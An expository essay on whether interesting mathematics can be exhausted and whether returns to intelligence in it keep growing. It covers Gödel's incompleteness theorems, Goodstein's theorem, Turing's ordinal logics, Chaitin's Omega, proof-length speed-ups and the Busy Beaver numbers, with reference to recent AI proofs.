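# Whether Interesting Mathematics Can Be Exhausted, and Whether Returns to Intelligence in It Keep Growing

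## What it would mean to run out of mathematics

Mathematicians have never run short of theorems to prove. Whether that would stay true for a reasoner far more capable than any human is a question for logic, computer science and philosophy, and it has two parts. The first is whether the mathematics worth discovering ever comes to an end. The second is whether returns to intelligence hold up, so that each further gain in a reasoner's ability keeps producing more discovery, or whether each gain produces less than the one before.

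Whether interesting mathematics can run out and whether returns to intelligence in it keep growing are separate questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the other. For example, Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number (a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself), so the supply of primes is endless. But finding new ones takes more and more work. If each candidate is tested by dividing it by every number up to its square root, a ten-digit candidate can take about 100,000 divisions and a twenty-digit candidate about ten billion. Much better tests exist, but the work they require also grows with the number of digits. A jigsaw puzzle is the opposite case, because it has a limited number of pieces but each one placed makes the next easier to place.

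Until recently nobody had much practical reason to care whether mathematics could run out. Now AI systems prove major open conjectures. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, and Hadari and Koberda (2026) discuss the proof in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*. In May of that year, after an AI had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, a mathematician bet in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that progress was not about to plateau, and over the next six months it did not. Among writers on the long-term future, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already asked, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), what would be left for minds much more capable than ours to find interesting.

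*The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, uses "math is solved" to mean that AI working alone can solve any problem that a human and an AI can solve together. This is the premise of a thought experiment, and Kontorovich doesn't believe it is true today or will be in the foreseeable future. The phrase can mislead because the premise is about who can solve problems, so it could be true while endless problems remain unsolved, or false when only a dozen are left.

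### What a proof is

To ask whether theorems run out, one needs a definition of a theorem that doesn't depend on opinion. Logicians get one from a formal system, which consists of a fixed language, a list of axioms (statements the system accepts without proof) and some rules of inference, all so explicit that a machine can check every step.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) use in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. Its language has a symbol 0 and a symbol S, for "the next number after", so that S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. Two of its axioms fix the meaning of addition:

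- a + 0 = a
- a + Sb = S(a + b)

The rules allow a reasoner to put any number in place of a letter and to swap equals for equals. Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the axiom for a + Sb, with S0 for a and 0 for b.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the axiom for a + 0, with S0 for a.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, from line 1, after swapping S0 + 0 for S0.

A proof is a list of this kind, in which every line is an axiom or follows from axioms and earlier lines by a rule. A theorem is the last line of such a list. Real proofs are far longer but fit the same definition.

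The statement Sa + b = S(a + b) has to be proved, unlike the similar axiom for a + Sb, where the S is on the other number. Filling in numbers proves only single cases. Proving all the cases at once takes induction, another principle of Peano arithmetic, which says that if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. The statement holds when b is 0, since both sides equal Sa. If it holds for b, then Sa + Sb = S(Sa + b) = SS(a + b) = S(a + Sb), so it holds for the next number too. This proof covers infinitely many sums in a few lines, and later proofs can cite the result in one line. Much of the power of mathematics comes from this kind of reuse.

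Because the rules are mechanical, software can check proofs. Lean, a proof assistant that appeared in 2013, has become more popular among mathematicians than any other, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) says that when a proof is formally verified, its correctness no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence.

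De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for something that people can share and follow and that gives them insight. It is reasonable to want this from mathematics, but once a machine has checked a derivation, the statement follows from the axioms whether or not anyone understands why.

### Four ways to run out

A given kind of mathematics is exhausted when none of it is left to find. Whether this can happen depends on the kind, and so does the sort of argument that could settle the question.

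One way to run out of mathematics would be to know every true mathematical statement. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the usual sort, if it is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves infinitely many statements independent, meaning that they can be neither proved nor refuted within the system. So no single such system can prove every mathematical truth.

The provable statements of one fixed system never run out. Joining ten theorems in pairs with the word "and" gives roughly a hundred new theorems, and pairing those gives about ten thousand. Barkeshli and colleagues, who call this the silliest example, point out that the number squares at every round, so after five rounds there are about 10³² theorems. This offers almost no reassurance, because nobody wants any of these theorems, and it means that a bare count of theorems can't measure discovery.

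Reachable mathematics consists of the theorems that a reasoner with given time, memory and energy could actually prove. It always runs out, because finite resources allow only finitely many steps. How large the reachable part is and how much of value lies outside it are open questions for the theory of computation and, ultimately, physics. Hadari and Koberda distinguish between what a mathematical community could develop by some deadline, what it could develop with no deadline, and what is merely compatible with its formal framework. Even with unlimited time, a community might miss some mathematics because its members may be unable to form certain concepts.

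Barkeshli and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from the limits on reach. They argue that because AI systems will always have bounded computing power and the space of theorems explodes, the machines will leave plenty of directions untouched, however many systems people launch. They are surely right about the number of directions, but nearly all of those "and" theorems will stay untouched as well. To support the hopeful conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that a fair share of the neglected directions are worth someone's time.

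Most people who worry about running out of mathematics mean interesting mathematics, and any argument about whether that can run out needs a standard of interest. If the standard is insight for human readers, as De Toffoli and Duede hold, the supply ends when people can no longer understand new results, if not sooner. If the standard is usefulness in proving other theorems, a machine could go on long after that point. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that interest has to fade gradually, so there would be no clear last interesting theorem. They draw this from an old joke that every whole number is interesting, because the smallest uninteresting one would be interesting for that very reason. Judging whether interest fades to nothing requires both a philosophical view of what makes a result worth having and evidence about the mathematics that people and programs have found so far. Hadari and Koberda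 think it plausible that the supply of interesting results is inexhaustible, but they acknowledge that others disagree.

The dissenter they cite, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, objects to infinity itself. In *Opinion 108*, Zeilberger (2010) calls finite mathematics more natural and more beautiful, and says of the infinite, "I always found something repulsive about it." Ultrafinitists doubt that there are infinitely many mathematical things. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, who organized a conference for them, thinks their view should be among the options considered, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?*, which also reports that they have yet to agree on an official theory. If ultrafinitists are right, the pairing of theorems has to stop somewhere. But a finite stock could still be far larger than anything a physical reasoner could get through, so the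 questions about reachable and interesting mathematics would remain more or less the same.

### Smarter, faster and more numerous

The question about returns also needs careful definitions, because a discovery depends on several things. Compute is the number of elementary operations a reasoner can perform, and time is how long it has to perform them. Axioms are the assumptions it starts from. Data in mathematics mostly means examples and earlier results. For example, someone who tabulates the corners, edges and faces of a few solids (8, 12 and 6 for a cube, 4, 6 and 4 for a triangular pyramid) may notice that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2, which gives them a conjecture to try to prove. Ability is how well the reasoner turns a given amount of computation and information into results.

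Axioms are the easiest to distinguish from the rest. For centuries people tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. They could not have succeeded, because the other axioms also hold in hyperbolic geometry, where the postulate is false. A cleverer reasoner would have failed too, though it might have seen sooner that the attempt was hopeless.

Speed and ability are harder to separate, since both let a reasoner finish sooner. A rough model from Barkeshli and colleagues shows the difference. If a prover has b options at each step and the target proof is D steps long, blind search takes about b to the power D attempts. With ten options per step, 10²⁰ attempts are enough for a proof of 20 steps. A machine a thousand times faster could reach 23 steps in the same time, as could a thousand copies that divide the work perfectly.

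A better method can also find longer proofs on the same hardware. If the prover searches forward from the axioms and backward from the goal until the searches meet, a proof of 20 steps takes around 2 × 10¹⁰ attempts, and the old budget stretches to 39 steps, though the prover has to remember everything it has found. If the prover instead has enough judgment to discard seven of the ten options at every step without ever discarding the right one, the same budget reaches 41 steps. In this model, a modest improvement in judgment adds about twenty steps, compared with three from a thousandfold gain in speed.

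Good definitions and lemmas can do even more, because they shorten the proof itself. As of October 2025, the longest proof in Lean's main library of mathematics was about 600 lines. Barkeshli and colleagues report that its size grows to about 10¹⁰⁴ when every definition and lemma is expanded into basic terms. No computer will ever write that out. In principle, raw speed can substitute for ability, since a fast enough search would eventually find the right definitions too, but the computation required grows exponentially.

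Hadari and Koberda make a related point when they argue that operations per second do not capture the capacity of a mathematical community. Capacity also depends on memory, time, the mechanisms of reasoning, how members communicate and cooperate, and their power to create and retain abstractions. They combine all of these into one parameter, but questions about returns require separating them again. "More copies" is hard to classify because adding copies adds compute, while finding a better way for the same copies to share their work improves the team's ability.

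This is a practical difficulty as well as a conceptual one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes an account of an AI feat that reportedly took as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Nobody can tell from the result alone how much was due to ability and how much to the amount spent. A clearer sign of growing ability is when a much smaller model does this year what took a large one last year, a pattern that *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* treats as routine.

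### What "returns" means

Returns to intelligence are how much more a reasoner discovers when its ability increases but its compute, time, axioms and data stay the same. If F(a) is the amount a reasoner discovers at ability level a, the return to the next level is F(a + 1) − F(a). Returns diminish when this difference shrinks as a increases.

Diminishing returns can add up to either a limited or an unlimited total. Suppose the nth step in ability adds 100 divided by n results, so that successive steps add 100, 50, 33, 25 and so on. Each step adds less than the one before, but the total eventually passes any number. If the additions halve each time instead, to 100, 50, 25 and so on, the total never reaches 200. The early figures are similar in the two cases, and someone who saw only the first two steps could not tell whether the total had a limit.

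If compute and time are fixed, there is a limit to how much mathematics a reasoner can discover, however able it is. Even one that never took a wrong turn would still have to write its proofs down, and a fixed number of operations can write only so many symbols. The open questions are how far present reasoners are from that limit, and how much the limit rises when compute grows along with ability.

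Measuring returns to ability also requires units, and ability has no natural scale. If output doubles with every level of ability, someone can relabel the levels by their output, and the accelerating returns become constant without any change in the world. A claim that returns diminish therefore means little until its author says what counts as an equal step in ability. Discovery needs a unit too. The "and" theorems rule out simply counting theorems, so anyone who wants to measure returns must first decide how much one theorem is worth compared with another.

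## Why no fixed set of axioms captures all mathematical truth

Gödel proved in 1931 that no single formal system captures every truth about the whole numbers, let alone all of mathematics.

### A sentence about its own proof

Gödel's *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* begins by observing that mathematicians had formalized large parts of their subject, so that proofs follow a few mechanical rules. Arithmetic can describe such proofs, and Gödel uses this fact to prove his incompleteness theorem.

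The description needs a code that assigns every symbol a number, say 1 for "0" and 3 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 becomes the list 1, 3, 1. Using these entries as exponents of successive primes turns the list into a single number, 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Every whole number breaks into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from 270. A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method gives it a code. Whether the number x codes a proof of the formula with code y is then a question about whole numbers, and a machine can answer it by calculation. Gödel showed that the language of arithmetic can express any calculation of this kind.

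The next step is to build a sentence about its own provability. Take a formula with a blank in it where a number could go. The formula has a code, n, and nothing prevents us from putting n itself into the blank. Write d(n) for the code of the sentence that results. Now consider this formula, in which y is the blank:

No x codes a proof of the sentence with code d(y).

This formula has a code too. Call it k, put k in for y, and call the result G:

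No x codes a proof of the sentence with code d(k).

By definition, d(k) is the code of the sentence we get by putting k into the formula with code k. That sentence is G. So G is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. G contains only a recipe for calculating a number, which is G's own code, so its construction is not circular.

Suppose Peano arithmetic proved G. The proof would have a code, p, and Peano arithmetic could verify by calculation that p codes a proof of G. It would then also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. A consistent system can't prove both, so if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has no proof of G. G is true exactly when it has no such proof, so in that case G is true. Peano arithmetic also can't refute G, as long as it never proves that a number with some checkable property exists when there is no such number. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found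 a different sentence that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute as long as it is consistent, and Raatikainen's *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states the theorem in this improved form.

Adding G as an axiom makes G provable, but the enlarged system has a new set of proofs, and so a new sentence of the same kind that it can't prove.

Peano arithmetic can also carry out the argument above, so it proves that if it is consistent, then G is true. It therefore can't prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G, which it can't. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Both theorems hold for very weak systems of arithmetic and for set theory with strong extra axioms, a generality Koellner (2018) stresses in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. They don't apply to Euclidean geometry, which has a complete set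 of axioms, so a machine could in principle settle every question in its formal language.

Koellner also notes that the gaps begin with statements that all numbers have some property a machine can check. G is one of these, and so is the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. By contrast, if some number has a checkable property, Peano arithmetic can prove that one exists, because the proof only has to exhibit such a number.

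No program can list all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, whether or not it works by deduction. Suppose one could. The statement "program P eventually halts" can be coded as a statement of arithmetic, and either it or its negation is true, so we could find out whether P halts by waiting for one of the two to appear on the list. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P. If one could, someone could write a program D that takes any program, predicts whether it halts when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. Run on its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't. The limit applies to formal systems because a program can list a system's theorems by going through all strings of symbols and picking out the valid proofs.

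### Goodstein's theorem

Nobody would have wanted to prove G if Gödel hadn't constructed it, but a theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 suggests that not all the missing truths are like that.

Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and carry on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the numbers climb:

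| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Goodstein's theorem is that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. The number of steps it takes from 4 has more than 121 million digits.

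The proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω², ω^ω and beyond. Any decreasing sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps. From ω, the next step down must land on a counting number, and only finitely many steps can follow. The last column of the table pairs each number with an ordinal by replacing the base with ω. Changing the base therefore leaves the ordinal unchanged, while subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals keep decreasing even while the numbers grow, and since the ordinals can't decrease forever, the sequence must reach 0.

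This proof uses ordinals, so it is a proof in set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Adding the theorem as a premise would allow Peano arithmetic to prove its own consistency, which Gödel had shown it can't do unaided. Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence ends for any particular starting number, but not the general statement that it ends for all of them.

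Greater reasoning ability can't make up for missing axioms. A brilliant reasoner who accepts only the axioms of Peano arithmetic will never prove Goodstein's theorem, but a decent student who accepts ordinals can follow the proof in an afternoon.

### Gödel on minds and machines

Gödel gave his Gibbs lecture, *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*, at Brown University on 26 December 1951. In it he held that mathematics is inexhaustible in the sense that "no well-defined system of correct axioms" can contain all of it.

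Gödel distinguished all the true statements of mathematics from all the statements that an idealized human mind could ever prove. The incompleteness theorems concern the true statements. He claimed only that either this mind can prove more than any machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that it can never solve, or both.

Suppose some machine could produce exactly the statements that the mind can prove. Those statements would amount to the theorems of a formal system. If the mind proves only truths, then all the theorems are true, and by the incompleteness theorem there is a truth the system cannot prove. The mind cannot prove that truth either.

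Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical truth is beyond its reach, but he didn't think he could prove either. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued that the incompleteness theorems do prove that minds surpass machines because, they said, a person can see that any machine's Gödel sentence is true. Koellner objects that to see this, the person has to know that the machine's axioms are correct, and a machine that matched the human mind could be one whose correctness no human could ever establish. He then makes assumptions that favor the argument, including an idealized mind that knows logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Even then, work by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the assumptions.

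The disjunction is settled for a reasoner that is a computer program. If the program is fixed, takes no outside input and never asserts a falsehood, it will never prove some truths of arithmetic.

### Adding axioms without end

The natural response is to keep adding what's missing, which Turing tried in 1939 with what he called ordinal logics. We start with Peano arithmetic and add a reflection principle, which states that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The new system proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent but can't prove its own consistency, so we add a reflection principle for the new system, and so on. After infinitely many rounds, we combine all the axioms so far into one system, called stage ω, and continue to stage ω + 1 and beyond.

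Turing showed that if all numbers have some checkable property, then some version of this process proves that they do by stage ω + 1. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes both this result and its catch. The catch arises at stage ω, where the reasoner has infinitely many axioms and needs a program that lists them, because many different programs produce the same list.

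Turing chose a program that lists the axioms of stage ω while checking the numbers one by one for the property. As long as every number passes, it lists the usual axioms. If a number fails, it adds the axioms of stage ω + 1, which include the assumption that stage ω is consistent. Stage ω would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. At stage ω + 1 the reasoner has this assumption, and so can conclude that no number fails.

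The derivation is valid but close to a cheat, because the peculiar program lists the usual axioms only if every number has the property. Someone who doesn't already know that every number has it has no reason to trust stage ω + 1.

Turing conjectured that every truth of arithmetic has a proof of this sort. In 1962 Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture but also proved that it holds if each round adds a somewhat stronger principle. The principle is roughly that if the system proves a formula for each number separately, the formula is true of all numbers. This second result is Feferman's completeness theorem. Pakhomov and colleagues read it as a negative result rather than a way around Gödel. Feferman's proof never needs to go past one particular ordinal, however hard the truth, so the answers must come from the choice of programs and not from the number of rounds. With natural choices, more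 rounds do yield stronger systems, but no single program-generated path proves even all the truths of the simplest kind that Peano arithmetic misses.

Some single paths eventually reach every truth of arithmetic, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), they are so complicated that even methods of definition far more powerful than any computer can't define one. Knowing which path to take is at least as hard as solving the problems the path was meant to solve.

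### Counting what axioms can settle

Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who spent much of his career at IBM, found a way to put numbers on this limit. Take a computer that can run any program, and feed it a program made by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability that it eventually halts is a number called Omega:

Ω = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that halt

Each term is the chance that the coin tosses produce that program. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1. If the only halting programs were 0 and 110, Omega would be 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary.

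The first N bits of the real Omega are enough to determine which programs of N bits or fewer halt. If we know those bits, we can run all programs in parallel and add each one's term to a running total when it halts. Eventually the total agrees with Omega to N bits. At that point, any program of N bits or fewer that hasn't halted never will, since its term would push the total too high. No program much shorter than N bits can therefore print the first N bits of Omega, because a short program can't contain that much information.

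The same goes for axioms. A formal system can be measured by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates all its theorems. Chaitin states in *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics* that an N-bit system that proves only truths about Omega can settle at most N + c of Omega's bits, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system. If it could settle many more, a short program could search through its theorems and print those bits. Omega's bits also appear outside computer science. Chaitin wrote down an equation with about twenty thousand unknowns and one adjustable number k. The equation has infinitely many whole-number solutions if the kth bit of Omega is 1 and finitely many if it is 0.

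Chaitin has proposed measuring intellectual progress by how many bits of Omega people have determined. This measure is appealing because it is objective and has no upper limit, but it isn't what most people mean by progress. Proving an old conjecture from existing axioms, for example, doesn't increase the number of bits those axioms can settle. The exact bits also depend on which computer is used to define Omega, which is odd for a measure of human achievement.

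The theorem's limit on ability is hard to get around, though. Two reasoners who start from the same axioms face the same limit on how many bits of Omega they can determine, even if one is a million times as able. The abler one may approach that limit sooner, but more ability or compute won't get it past the limit, so returns to intelligence on this kind of problem eventually fall to zero.

If a more capable reasoner is a program, it can't escape this limit by choosing better axioms, because its method of choosing them is part of the program. The number of bits of Omega it can correctly determine is bounded by the length of its code plus any information it receives from outside. It could guess more bits by tossing coins, but Chaitin points out that each independent bit of an axiom guessed this way has only an even chance of being right. Twenty such guesses would all be right about one time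 in a million.

These results don't establish how often incompleteness matters in practice. Chaitin suggested that mathematicians might adopt P ≠ NP as an axiom (roughly, the claim that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve), and also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as a candidate. But the Riemann hypothesis didn't need to be made an axiom, because it was proved in November 2026. Hadari and Koberda put the proof at about seventeen million lines of Lean code. When a conjecture goes unproved for a century and a half, mathematicians can't easily tell whether they lack the axioms or the ability to prove it, and in this case they lacked the ability.

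### Discovering axioms or choosing them

Gödel thought people could find the missing axioms. According to Feferman's article *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (1999), Gödel called for new axioms to settle problems in arithmetic from 1931 until his death. From 1947 he also wanted them for the continuum hypothesis, the conjecture that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen between them showed that the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, can neither refute nor prove the hypothesis.

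In both cases Gödel mostly looked to larger infinities. This search led to large cardinal axioms, each of which states that an infinite set of some enormous size exists. The smallest common example is an inaccessible cardinal, a size too big to reach from smaller sets by the usual ways of building bigger ones. If one exists, the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC can't prove its own consistency. An axiom about an enormous infinite set therefore settles a statement about whole numbers, namely that no number codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC.

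Koellner describes a more modest version of the same progression to stronger theories. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but a theory of sets of numbers can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. That theory can't prove its own consistency either, but a theory of sets of those sets can, and the pattern repeats at each level.

The continuum hypothesis has been harder to settle. The large cardinal axioms now in use don't decide it, so people have looked for other kinds of axioms. The set theorist Hugh Woodin argued around 2000 for axioms that would make the hypothesis false, and later pursued a different programme that would make it true. His change of direction counts somewhat against the idea that anyone who thinks hard enough will feel compelled to accept the new axioms, although people also change their minds when they are trying to discover something. Feferman, who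 admitted to being far from unbiased, reported considerable disagreement about what logicians' results mean for Gödel's programme.

Gödel believed that the new axioms would be discoveries. In the Gibbs lecture he argued that if there are problems the mind can never solve, then mathematics can't be merely our creation, because a creator knows everything about what it has created. This argument seems weak, since people invented the rules of chess and nobody knows whether White can force a win. The mathematician Edward Nelson took the opposite view to Gödel's, describing mathematics as being about "the truth you choose to believe", according to Quanta Magazine.

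Whether the choice of axioms is a matter of taste plausibly depends on the part of mathematics. In arithmetic, a consistent axiom can still be false. Suppose someone adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then so is the new system, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But the new system proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and there is no such number. Anyone who picks axioms for arithmetic by taste can make this sort of mistake. By contrast, no calculation with whole numbers could show that it was wrong to accept the continuum hypothesis, or wrong to reject it. Mathematicians may keep both versions of set theory, as they kept both Euclidean and hyperbolic geometry.

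Hadari and Koberda hope that communities of artificial reasoners, developing mathematics separately from one another, would find fruitful axioms that people haven't thought of. That could happen, but these communities would be choosing axioms by how productive they are, and no mechanical test of truth can work for all axioms.

### If there is no infinity

Everything so far assumes that there are infinitely many whole numbers, which ultrafinitists reject. Zeilberger (2026), in *Ultrafinitism*, holds that the mathematical universe is finite, like the physical one, though enormous.

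Goodstein's theorem makes this view easier to sympathize with. The theorem implies that the sequence starting from 4 reaches 0, but only after more steps than any physical process could carry out. According to Quanta Magazine, Zeilberger cares whether something is feasible, and by that standard it isn't clear what "reaches 0" means here. The logician Harvey Friedman once tried to find out where numbers stop by asking the ultrafinitist Alexander Esenin-Volpin whether each successive power of 2 exists. Esenin-Volpin said yes every time, but took longer to answer as the numbers grew.

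This view requires giving up a lot. Nelson tried to build arithmetic on axioms that don't assume infinity and found that they couldn't even prove that a + b always equals b + a. Weakening the axioms doesn't remove incompleteness, since Gödel's theorems hold even for very weak systems. To avoid this, an ultrafinitist has to say that sentences about all numbers have no meaning as they stand. Zeilberger says so in *Opinion 108*, where he wants mathematicians to replace the word "undecidable" with "not even wrong" and to read a law like m + n = n + m as a rule about symbols rather than a claim about infinitely many cases.

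Hadari and Koberda cite Zeilberger's *Opinion 108* as dissent from the view that the supply of interesting results is inexhaustible. The essay supports that dissent only in the sense that if nothing is infinite, the supply isn't either. It makes no argument about how many interesting results there are or whether anyone could get through them. The closest it comes is a ranking by beauty, in which Zeilberger gives set theory 8 out of 10 and places the best theorems about finite objects above it.

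### Endless truths and interesting ones

For everyone else, Gödel's theorem guarantees that truths never run out, but not that they are interesting. Omega, for example, has infinitely many bits, and no fixed set of axioms settles more than finitely many of them. Yet hardly anyone would care whether bit number 10,000 is a 0 or a 1. A list of the bits would be about as dull to read as a list of the "and" theorems, though the bits are harder to obtain.

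At least one of the missing truths, Goodstein's theorem, is interesting, and logicians have found others. Whether there are infinitely many is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how people measure interest. Feferman, in *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics*, remarks that Gödel's results are famous but their actual importance for mathematics is little understood. Chaitin, in *Meta Math!*, is confident that each question we answer raises ten new and much harder ones. That may well be true of the questions mathematicians care about, but it's an observation about research so far, and the incompleteness theorems don't imply it.

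## How much of mathematics a finite reasoner can reach

A theorem can be out of reach in practice because every proof of it is too long to write down or too hard to find.

### Short statements with long proofs

Suppose a reasoner could compute a number f(n) for each n such that every theorem of Peano arithmetic with n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. The reasoner could then find out whether a statement with n symbols is a theorem by checking whether any string of up to f(n) symbols proves it, even if f(n) were huge.

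No program can calculate such a rule. If one could, a program could also decide which statements are theorems of Peano arithmetic, including statements of the form "program P eventually halts". Peano arithmetic proves every true statement of this form, since a record of the run is a proof. If Peano arithmetic proves no false ones, the program could therefore decide which programs halt, which Turing showed no program can do.

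No program can use a theorem's length to calculate an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If the limit for a theorem of n symbols is set at 10ⁿ, or even at a tower of n tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on), infinitely many theorems have no proof that short.

Gödel's method of building sentences about their own proofs gives explicit examples, such as this one:

This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols.

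The same argument as for G shows that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true and any proof of it in Peano arithmetic has at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. Such a proof does exist, because all the shorter strings can be checked one at a time within Peano arithmetic. But if we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument that the sentence is true becomes a formal proof that might take a few pages.

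Gödel's 1936 paper *On the Length of Proofs* announced a general result of this kind, known as Gödel's speed-up theorem. It compares arithmetic with the stronger theory that also covers sets of numbers. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems of arithmetic have a proof of some length k in the stronger theory but no proof shorter than f(k) in arithmetic.

In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed that adding any axiom A that Peano arithmetic can't already prove similarly shortens some proofs. With A as an axiom, every statement of the form "A or B" has a proof of a line or two. Without A, proving "A or B" amounts to proving B from the assumption that A is false, and no computable function limits how long that proof may have to be.

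Theorems like "A or B" are no more interesting than the "and" theorems, but Friedman found a theorem with a very long shortest proof that mathematicians might care about. It concerns trees, which are branching diagrams of points and lines. If n is large enough, any list of n trees in which the kth has at most k + 10 points must include a tree that fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove that such an n exists, but the number of symbols in its shortest proof is larger than the value of an exponential tower of a thousand 2s. There is a short proof in the theory of sets of numbers.

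A reasoner with fixed resources can gain more from one new axiom that shortens proofs than from any increase in speed. But the axiom may be false, and then a short proof that relies on it doesn't show that the theorem is true.

### The Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show how soon trouble of this sort begins. They concern Turing machines, which are about the simplest programs there are. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, one cell at a time, and is always in one of a few states. Its rules specify what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Here is a machine with two states:

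| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, enter B | write 1, move left, enter B |
| B | write 1, move left, enter A | halt |

This machine halts on its sixth step if it starts in state A on a tape of 0s. BB(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take before halting, starting from a tape of 0s. Some two-state machines run forever, but none that halts takes more than six steps, so BB(2) = 6. The first four values of BB(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

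Anyone who knew BB(n) could run an n-state machine for that many steps to find out whether it halts. So no program can compute BB(n), or even an upper bound on it, for every n.

Some individual values of the Busy Beaver function can still be determined. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The following year Allen Brady, who had worked out BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of whose contributors had no academic affiliation, proved it in 2024.

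There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the rules of a five-state machine. The group's program starts with no rules and adds one only when the machine needs it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines to consider. Those that halt are easy to identify, since a computer can run them for 47 million steps.

Running a machine can't prove that it never halts. A configuration consists of the contents of the tape, the machine's position and its state. The group's main method was to look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one and has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set runs forever. For example, suppose a machine moves right and stays in state A whenever it reads a 0 in state A. The set "in state A, with only 0s on the tape" is enough to prove that it never halts.

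Automatic methods settled all but 13 machines, and people wrote individual proofs for those. One of the 13 falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines. In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys completed a proof in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, that covers all the machines. The proof now takes about 45 minutes to check on 13 processor cores.

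### Six states and beyond

Adding a sixth state changes the scale of the problem completely. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page that the researchers maintain, gives a lower bound that mxdys proved in June 2025 and that was still the record in late November 2026:

BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10

Here 10↑↑n means a tower of n tens, so 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The rightmost part of the bound, 10↑↑8.10, is a tower of slightly more than eight tens. The value of that tower is the number of tens in a second tower, and the value of the second tower is the number of tens in the bound. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that even the lower bound from 2022 was too large to write out in decimal with a digit on every atom in the universe.

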